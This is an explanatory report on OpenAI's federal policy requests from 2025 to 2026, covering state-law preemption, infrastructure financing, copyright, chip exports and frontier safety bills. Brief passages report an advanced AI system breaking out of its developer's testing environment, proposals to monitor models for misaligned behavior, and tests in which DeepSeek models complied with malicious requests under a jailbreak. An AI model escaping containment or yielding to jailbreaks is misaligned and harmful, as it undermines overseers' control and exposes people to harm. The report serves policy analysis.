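# OpenAI's federal policy agenda: the Economic Blueprint, the AI Action Plan submission and the lobbying behind them

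## What did OpenAI ask the US government for in early 2025, and what did the AI Action Plan adopt?

OpenAI set out what it wanted from the US government in two 15-page documents in early 2025. The first, a general policy paper titled *AI in America* and usually called the Economic Blueprint, came out on 13 January. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, sent the second to the White House on 13 March in response to its call for ideas for a national AI strategy. In these documents, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, legal freedom to train models on copyrighted work, export rules that would spread American AI abroad, and public help in paying for data centers and power. The Trump administration published its strategy, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. The plan adopted much of this list but left out most of what needed an act of Congress or new public money.

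Three legal terms recur in the documents. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission; courts apply it case by case. Export controls are rules on which goods and technology a company may sell abroad, and to whom. The controls at issue here cover advanced AI chips. The AI diffusion rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers with different access to those chips.

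In the two months between the documents, Donald Trump took office, on 20 January, and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". On 23 January he signed his own order calling for the Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took public comments from 6 February to 15 March. In the same period, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American systems.

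### The Economic Blueprint

Lehane opened the Blueprint with the early history of the car. Europeans invented it, he wrote, but Britain stunted its own industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and limited cars to 4 miles per hour. American officials built roads instead, and the federal government connected them with a national highway system. OpenAI wanted the federal government to remove obstacles for AI as it had for carmakers, "including by preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules".

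The history fits the comparison only loosely. Parliament wrote the 1865 act for steam-powered road engines, about twenty years before the first gasoline cars, and American states still license drivers and write most traffic law. If anything, cars are an example of federal and state rules working together.

The Blueprint has three parts. "Competitiveness and Security" deals with frontier models, which OpenAI defined as the large language models that lead on capability benchmarks. The company proposed a voluntary arrangement in which developers would test their models with national security agencies, and the government would share threat briefings and secure computing facilities. Participating companies would gain preemption from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wanted export policies that let American firms share models with allies while keeping them from adversaries. This part also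 sets out "democratic AI", the company's phrase for AI built on free markets, freedom for users and developers within common safety standards, and limits on governments' use of the technology against their own citizens or other states.

"Rules of the Road" is mostly about what companies should do. OpenAI called on developers to guard against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to attach provenance data, a record of where a file came from, to all AI-generated images, audio and video. It wanted people to be able to personalize their AI tools and, in exchange, to take responsibility for how they use them. It also said states could serve as "laboratories for democracy" by trying out AI in schools and healthcare.

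The longest list of requests is under "Infrastructure as Destiny". OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects and warned that the money would go to China-backed ones if the United States was slow. It asked for special zones with faster permits, digitized government records, an alliance of friendly countries to pool capital and supply chains, funding for a national research computing resource, and "dramatically increased" federal spending on power lines and data links. It also proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing power. The list ends with "Federal backstops for high-value AI public works", a phrase that caused the company some trouble ten months later. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the February reissue of the paper, added proposals on training electricians, construction workers and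 other tradespeople, and left the passage on backstops unchanged.

### The March submission

Lehane's March submission had five parts: preemption, export controls, copyright, infrastructure, and government adoption of AI. On preemption, he again offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state rules. On exports, he proposed keeping the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule but moving many more countries into the top one. On copyright, he asked the government to defend fair use for AI training, at home and in dealings with other countries.

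He said the proposals were derived from the Blueprint and updated it only on copyright. The January Blueprint had covered copyright in a single item on its infrastructure list, which said that AI should be able to learn from publicly available information, as people do, and that creators should be protected from unauthorized digital replicas. The March submission gave copyright its own chapter, explicitly addressed copyrighted material, and dropped the line about replicas.

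The March submission also omits Rules of the Road. It contains nothing on child sexual abuse material or on labeling AI-generated media, and it mentions states mainly as the source of 781 AI bills that Lehane had counted so far that year. This may be partly because OSTP had asked for federal policy priorities, and most of Rules of the Road concerned what companies should do. Still, the submission has much more about what the government should do for the industry than about what the industry should do for the public.

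OpenAI's tone moved toward the new administration's in the March submission, which opens with a quotation from Trump's January order, mentions Vice President Vance in its first paragraph, and uses the word "freedom" in the titles of its chapters on preemption and copyright. The January Blueprint had described China as a competitor for investment. In the submission, Lehane used R1 to argue that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and he tied nearly every request to that claim. The job forecasts also grew, from tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs in the Blueprint to hundreds of thousands of jobs in the submission.

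Money came first in the infrastructure chapter. Data centers are capital-intensive, Lehane wrote, particularly for newcomers that compete with "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. He endorsed three remedies and credited all of them to the administration:

- a sovereign wealth fund or similar investment vehicle;
- "government offtake and guarantees", where offtake means a promise to buy a project's output, in this case computing power, before anyone has built it;
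- tax credits, loans and other forms of credit enhancement, the general term for anything that makes a loan safer for the lender and so cheaper for the borrower.

The infrastructure proposals were more specific than in January. A National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, would expand power lines, fiber-optic links and natural gas pipelines. Lehane noted that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. Local, state and federal governments would also work with industry to create AI Economic Zones, which would speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. Projects in the zones might skip the usual federal environmental review, for example through a national security waiver, and investors might get tax incentives. Lehane also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to put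 orders for data centers' gas turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other customers' orders. He proposed letting families spend tax-advantaged college savings on training for AI-related trades.

The chapter on government adoption opens with a complaint about FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies may use them. According to Lehane, approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial standard, with no clear evidence that the longer process protected government data any better. He proposed a faster path for vendors that met certain criteria, which could include US incorporation, clearance for classified work, a recent outside security test, and having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. A temporary waiver could let agencies try new tools about 12 months earlier. The criteria would have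 suited OpenAI very well, but a small firm that built its product on another company's model would not have met the last one.

Lehane also asked the government to fund custom models trained on classified data for tasks with no commercial market, such as satellite image analysis, and to secure the computing power for them early. Getting the clearance a company needs for such work could take a year or longer, and he also wanted the government to speed up that process for frontier AI developers.

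### The financing request and the "backstop" dispute

OpenAI again raised the question of federal financial support in a letter to OSTP on 27 October 2025. In it, Lehane (2025) described an "electron gap" between China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States, which added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year and for the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, AI servers and grid equipment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts that credit at 35%, so a company that spent $10 billion on a qualifying project could take $3.5 billion off its tax bill. For manufacturers of grid parts and producers of materials such as copper and electrical steel, Lehane proposed grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees. A loan guarantee lowers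 the borrower's interest rate but puts taxpayers at risk, because the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot.

The letter drew little notice until 5 November, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as The Edge Singapore reported. Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar backed away from the remark that evening in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*: "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point." David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Officials then told Bloomberg that the idea was not under consideration, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

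Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also responded on 6 November, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories with the government but had not formally applied (Reuters, *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*, 2025). He continued to defend the tax credit, calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" in a post carried by LexisNexis.

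Altman's denial may well be accurate about OpenAI's own data centers, but Friar had more or less restated company policy. OpenAI had itself used the word "backstops" in January, when it argued that private markets alone might not pay for all the infrastructure AI needs and proposed purchase commitments and credit enhancements. Its example was new energy sources for data centers. In March, Lehane came closer to what Altman disowned, because he endorsed guarantees directly after a sentence on the cost of building data centers. Altman denied that OpenAI wanted the help for itself, but that distinction is thin, since OpenAI would have been among the largest potential users of any program open to the whole industry. Its October letter put its planned data center investment at over $400 billion in three years.

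Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, on 18 November to ask whether the administration planned to prop up AI companies with taxpayers' money (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She quoted the phrases "lean in" and "de-risking" from the October letter.

### What Anthropic and Google asked for

OpenAI's rivals answered the same call for comments. Like OpenAI, Google (2025) wanted preemption of state laws on frontier models, copyright rules that leave room for AI training, and faster FedRAMP approval. It criticized the AI diffusion rule more harshly than OpenAI did, saying the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta went further on copyright and asked Trump to declare unilaterally that training on protected works is fair use.

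Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, asked for neither preemption nor copyright protection. It focused on the government's ability to test powerful models, and argued that developers should have to run such tests if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, whereas OpenAI's scheme was entirely voluntary. The two companies also took opposing positions on chips. Anthropic wanted to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and to lower the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a license. Its requests on power and procurement were similar to the others', and included a target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027.

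Only OpenAI's submission called for federal purchase commitments and guarantees for AI infrastructure. Google mentioned government tools for "de-risking" investment in energy and the grid, and Anthropic suggested directing existing federal funds toward energy projects, but neither asked the government to back the financing of data centers.

### What the AI Action Plan adopted

The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the plan's text, which is available in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body for AI models and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

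| OpenAI's request | AI Action Plan | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws on frontier model security | Partly adopted | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds; no preemption, and no interference with "prudent" state laws |
| Voluntary federal testing of frontier models | Adopted | CAISI evaluates models for national security risks in partnership with developers |
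| Liability protection for companies that take part | Absent | No such item |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | Adopted | A Commerce Department program for export packages of chips, models, software and standards |
| A revised three-tier system for chip exports | Absent | No tiers; tighter enforcement, including location checks on chips |
| Defense of fair use for AI training | Absent | No item on copyright |
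| Digitized government data | Partly adopted | Wider access to federal and scientific datasets; nothing on paper records |
| Purchase commitments, guarantees and credit support | Absent | No such item for data centers |
| AI Economic Zones | Partly adopted | Exemptions from environmental review and federal land for data centers; no zones or tax incentives |
| National Transmission Highway Act | Partly adopted | Grid upgrades and faster connection of power plants; no act |
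| Training for electricians and other trades | Adopted | A national initiative on priority occupations, with more apprenticeships |
| Faster security approval and purchasing | Partly adopted | A shared procurement "toolbox" and wide staff access to frontier models; no item on FedRAMP |
| Classified computing and custom models | Partly adopted | Security standards for data centers and more classified computing; no funding for custom models |

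The White House described the plan as a set of recommendations "that this Administration can deliver", which explains much of what it adopted and what it left out. Agencies can change permit rules, run export programs and test models under powers they already have. Preemption needs an act of Congress, as Lehane conceded in a footnote, and fair use was before the courts. The chip tiers are the exception, because the administration could have kept them on its own authority but chose not to.

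A request could still succeed if the plan left it out. By October Lehane was praising FedRAMP's new 20x process, which had replaced paperwork-heavy reviews with automated checks, and he asked the Pentagon to copy it.

The evidence doesn't support treating the adopted rows as a measure of OpenAI's influence. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official archive of OSTP's consultation, holds 10,068 responses. Several of the largest companies had asked for the same things, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* Anthropic also found many of its own recommendations in the plan. The administration held many of these views before anyone wrote in. Trump's order of 23 January already aimed to remove barriers to AI development, and Vance attacked "onerous regulation" in Paris on 11 February, a month before OpenAI's submission. Lehane quoted both men, so where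 the submission and the plan share wording, OpenAI may have borrowed it from the government.

The plan would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence if it contained a proposal that only OpenAI had made. The most likely candidates are the economic zones, the transmission act, the enlarged top tier for chip exports and the financing guarantees, but the plan contains none of them in the form OpenAI proposed. This is evidence against the submission having shaped the text, though it cannot rule out influence through private meetings, which a public docket does not record.

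## What became of the request to override state AI laws?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois had all passed safety legislation for frontier models since OpenAI made its request. In March 2025 OpenAI had offered to volunteer for federal testing in return for relief from state rules, but by September 2026 it wanted Congress to make safety rules mandatory and was endorsing state bills in the meantime. It still wanted federal preemption of state laws, but only once a federal framework existed.

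### The exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025

In the March submission, Lehane described a voluntary trade between the government and individual companies. A company would deal with the government through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department, perhaps a remodeled US AI Safety Institute. It would keep officials informed about its models' risks and capabilities, and could test models in secure facilities on federal premises. In return, the government would share classified threat intelligence, protect the information the company provided, and make it easier for the company to get federal contracts. The company would also get "liability protections including preemption" from certain state rules. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said part of the incentive to volunteer should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

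Preemption normally displaces a state law for everyone. Lehane's version would protect only participants, so a developer that stayed out would still have to obey California's laws. The submission set no passing standard for the tests and no penalty for a company whose model did badly. A participating company would therefore have been exempt from binding state rules without having to meet any binding safety rules in the federal process.

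Lehane was less clear about which state rules he meant. He wrote of giving companies relief from all 781 AI bills he had counted, but then specified preemption only for state rules "that focus on frontier model security". His example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm.

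On the narrow reading, preemption would have covered SB 1047 and later bills like it. States could still have regulated election deepfakes, biased hiring software, chatbots for children and police use of facial recognition. On the broad reading, preemption would also have covered state laws in those areas, along with California's rules on disclosing training data and watermarking AI-generated media. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a Bloomberg Government commentary, took the broad view and said that preemption could eliminate the 781 bills "instantly".

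The narrow reading fits the submission's wording better, and OpenAI adopted it explicitly in 2026. But on that reading, the figure of 781 bills is a poor measure of the problem, because few of them dealt with frontier model security and most bills in any legislature never become law.

### OpenAI's record on binding rules

The voluntary scheme was a retreat from what Altman had proposed to Congress two years earlier. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the license of a developer that broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits.

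In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who introduced SB 1047, to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill in his letter.

A company can consistently favor federal licensing and oppose a state safety law, but in 2025 OpenAI asked for no binding federal rule either. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model is released would be "disastrous". The change of administration may be part of the reason, because Trump had centered his AI policy on deregulation and a licensing proposal had little chance.

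### The Senate vote and the executive orders

House Republicans proposed a much broader preemption than OpenAI had specified. The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. State officials from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again.

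Trump then turned to executive action. The AI Action Plan had already directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. An executive order of 11 December 2025 went further, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety and on the states' own use of AI.

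An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute, and no federal statute set safety rules for frontier models. The order could discourage states from legislating, but it could not give developers the legal certainty that OpenAI wanted.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews resembled the testing OpenAI had proposed in 2025 in exchange for relief from state laws, but the order did not include that relief. By then OpenAI was asking for mandatory reviews.

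### Reverse federalism

OpenAI set out its new position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June. It calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states first develop and refine a common set of rules and Congress then adopts it nationwide. The approach depends on large states because no leading developer can afford to give up customers in California or New York. If those states agree on a rule, companies will probably follow it everywhere.

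OpenAI named three state measures as the model:

- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar after late amendments, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident where California generally allows 15 days.
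- Illinois's SB 315 passed the state legislature in the spring of 2026, shortly before OpenAI published its blueprint.

OpenAI now says that it has supported all three, but its support for SB 53 came late. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, Lehane wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, so under this proposal SB 53 would have required little of it. OpenAI welcomed the bill after Newsom signed it, while Anthropic had endorsed it before it passed. In New York, a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

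### The June 2026 blueprint

The blueprint uses the three state measures as the foundation for a federal law. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks, secure their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

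OpenAI also proposed a larger role for CAISI. Congress would first make the agency permanent, fund it, and give it the power to hire quickly and use classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, because CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

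The blueprint also calls for regular outside assessments of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Assessors certified by CAISI would check developers' own measurements, including those of models used only inside the company, which a test just before release would miss.

In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their powers over youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. This settles the ambiguity of 2025 in favor of the narrow reading. Preemption, which in 2025 was a reward for volunteering, would in 2026 follow from binding federal rules. Lehane had asked for liability protections, but the blueprint says that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors".

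OpenAI wants preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but it also wants CAISI's duties phased in as the agency grows. If the federal law overrode state rules as soon as Congress passed it, mandatory evaluations might not begin until years later.

### The federal bills of 2026

Two days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Roll Call reported, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Its safety duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft takes its revenue threshold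 from SB 53, along with much of its definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), so reverse federalism was working to that extent.

The draft's preemption covered more subjects than OpenAI's blueprint did. Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking. Neither is a frontier safety law. In the policy agenda it published a day before the draft, OpenAI (2026) supported requirements for provenance signals in AI-generated media.

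Trahan's office also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, leaving state attorneys general to enforce the new federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. It is also hard to separate laws on AI development from laws on its use, because some state laws cover both. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, placed duties on both the companies that build AI systems and those that use them.

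The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's home state also objected. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the bill would turn the floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported.

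On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In it, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. The reporting duty in OpenAI's June blueprint covered incidents with deployed models, so it might not have applied to an escape during testing.

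The revision won over several critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Others still objected to the preemption. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The same objection applies to OpenAI's blueprint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also faults the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

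The bill then ran out of time before the midterm elections. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the elections "essentially shut".

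Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, when every unpassed bill lapses and must be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an article with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### The call for mandatory rules in September 2026

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September during this stalemate, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He cited the capabilities of OpenAI's new Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution". He expected to support any federal bill that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not name one.

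The post goes further than the June blueprint in some respects. Lehane wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, meaning the pursuit of a goal in ways that violate human intent. He also wanted a duty to notify any organization if a model in development or testing broke through that organization's security controls and reached protected systems or data. That would cover at least some of the escapes that the June blueprint left out.

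He also endorsed four California bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them in the past. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would carry the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | Assessment organizations |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
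| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies |

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could affect only Newsom's decision to sign or veto them. Only SB 1119 would place substantial new duties on OpenAI itself.

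### One national rule or state action

The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no state can match. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs all three. The risks also cross state lines, and a developer trains one model for the whole country. Reporting deadlines and audit rules that differ by state raise costs without necessarily making models safer.

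Complaints about a patchwork of state laws are less convincing for frontier safety than for AI law in general. OpenAI itself says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 "share common requirements" and show a consensus. Large developers can probably meet all three with one compliance program and a few local adjustments. A startup might well struggle with fifty sets of rules on hiring software or chatbots, but OpenAI's blueprint would mostly leave those rules to the states.

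The main argument for state action is that states have passed frontier safety laws since 2025 and Congress has not. If the ten-year ban had survived the Senate, states could not have enforced the laws that OpenAI now wants Congress to build on. A permanent federal ceiling would also stop states from responding to new risks while Congress was deadlocked. Lehane partly accepted this in September, when he wrote that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But preemption would freeze state law on frontier risks unless Congress kept the federal rules up to date.

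### Does OpenAI want only rules that it already meets?

Much evidence supports this charge. OpenAI already takes part in voluntary CAISI testing, has signed the European code of practice and publishes its own safety framework. It is also already covered by SB 53, so a federal version of the same duties would add little to its costs and would free it from the state versions. Even the mandatory evaluation would mostly turn OpenAI's current practice into law, and the requirement would also apply to competitors that might otherwise skip testing.

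Lehane replies that the duties should fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not on startups or researchers. This answers the charge that OpenAI wants costly rules to keep out small competitors, because an exemption would favor those competitors. It doesn't answer the complaint that the rules would require little of OpenAI. The choice of threshold also matters. Lehane wants rules based on capability, while the June draft used revenue, so a new company with a very capable model and few sales would be covered under Lehane's approach but not under the draft.

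Some of what OpenAI has asked for goes beyond current practice and would be a real burden on the company. Annual audits would expose its internal controls to outsiders, and assessments of recursive self-improvement would cover models it has not released. Having to report break-ins by its own models could be embarrassing and expensive.

But none of these duties would let the government stop a release. In September Lehane called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop", but he did not say who would enforce them, and he did not withdraw the June position that CAISI should have no power to block a model. The agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have blocked one by refusing or revoking a license. OpenAI's 2026 program is much stricter than the voluntary scheme of 2025, but on this point it is weaker than Altman's proposal.

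## How did competition with China support the copyright and export proposals, and what happened to them?

OpenAI got a good part of what it wanted on copyright and exports, though little of it came through the AI Action Plan. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a federal court that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, as OpenAI had long argued, but the judge had not ruled by late November. On exports, the Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. That ended the planned limits on chip sales to friendly countries, which OpenAI disliked, but also the rule's three tiers of countries, which OpenAI wanted to keep. The administration later approved sales of advanced chips to China, although OpenAI had asked for tighter controls there.

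### The argument and its evidence

Lehane did not set out his argument about China step by step in the March submission, but it depends on four premises:

1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is determined to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. The American lead is small and shrinking.
3. Chinese developers will train on any data they can get, whatever copyright law says.
4. Countries that build on another nation's AI take on some of its political values.

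He reasoned that if Chinese developers ignore copyright, American developers need fair use to keep up. He also reasoned that if AI carries values, Washington should want as many countries as possible to buy American AI. State AI laws help China, he argued, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

China's State Council published the 2030 goal in 2017, though Lehane cited no source for it. His evidence that the US lead was narrow was DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning he conceded was "at best on par with several US models". That was a fair reading of one release, and the premise of a narrow lead has held up reasonably well. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese and trailed the leading American systems by some months.

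Lehane gave no evidence for the premise about data. He wrote that China was "unlikely to respect" other countries' copyright rules and that there was "little doubt" its developers would have unfettered access to protected works. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data, though he may well be right about what happens in practice. R1 is also a poor example, because its main advance came from reinforcement learning rather than from more books and articles. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and code.

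Lehane based the premise about values on comparisons with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and the Belt and Road, China's program of lending and construction abroad. He predicted that China would coerce countries that needed AI tools and infrastructure money into adopting systems like DeepSeek's. He gave no example of a country that had become more or less free because of whose AI it used.

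### Later findings on DeepSeek

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the CCP could force the company to manipulate its models or hand over user data, and that the models gave harmful instructions more readily than American ones.

The claim about harmful instructions has the most support. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated CCP narratives more often. Lehane had said the weak safeguards reflected the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property, but the Cisco test he linked to doesn't support that. R1 failed to block any of Cisco's 50 harmful prompts, but Meta's largest Llama model failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's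 own GPT-4o failed to block 86%.

The evidence for state control is weaker. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the company through his hedge fund. Chinese law lets the authorities demand data from companies, so the risk of compulsion is real, but this doesn't show that the state runs DeepSeek. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. This is the nearest thing to evidence of manipulation, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

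OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still doing this through disguised access. Anthropic reported the same month that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had said in *Nature* that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, though some were in the web pages it had collected. If the accusations are right, they support the premise that Chinese developers take whatever data they can. They also suggest that some of China's progress came from American models, and a ruling on fair use would not change that.

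### What OpenAI asked for on copyright

Lehane argued that training is already fair use because OpenAI's models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public, so the result is new and leaves the value of the originals intact. He also made a national security argument, writing that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

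His requests were modest by comparison. The government should:

- follow domestic debates and lawsuits, and weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk";
- stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies;
- track how much data American companies can use and whether other countries restrict it;
- open up more government-held data.

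Lehane's foreign criticism focused on the European Union, where copyright owners can opt out of commercial text and data mining. He also objected to a similar British proposal.

He did not propose a new statute, even though he listed the United States among democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute" and said that China benefits from the gap. OpenAI may have worried that asking Congress to legalize training would imply that the law did not already allow it.

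In January OpenAI had made a milder version of the same case. It complained about "developers in other countries" who ignored the owners of intellectual property, and warned that if the United States did nothing, the same content would train AI elsewhere "for the benefit of other economies". By March its warning had shifted from lost business to losing the race to China.

The March version is weakest where it claims that the AI race would be "over" without fair use. A company without fair use can still buy licenses, and OpenAI already had them from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a June 2025 case about Meta's use of books, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He wrote that if the works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

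The best answer to Chhabria is Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). Sag, a law professor who has defended this kind of copying since 2009, argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. Existing deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that a frontier model needs. The argument is persuasive for the open web, where most pages have no organized seller, but much less so for newspapers and book publishers, who are the ones suing.

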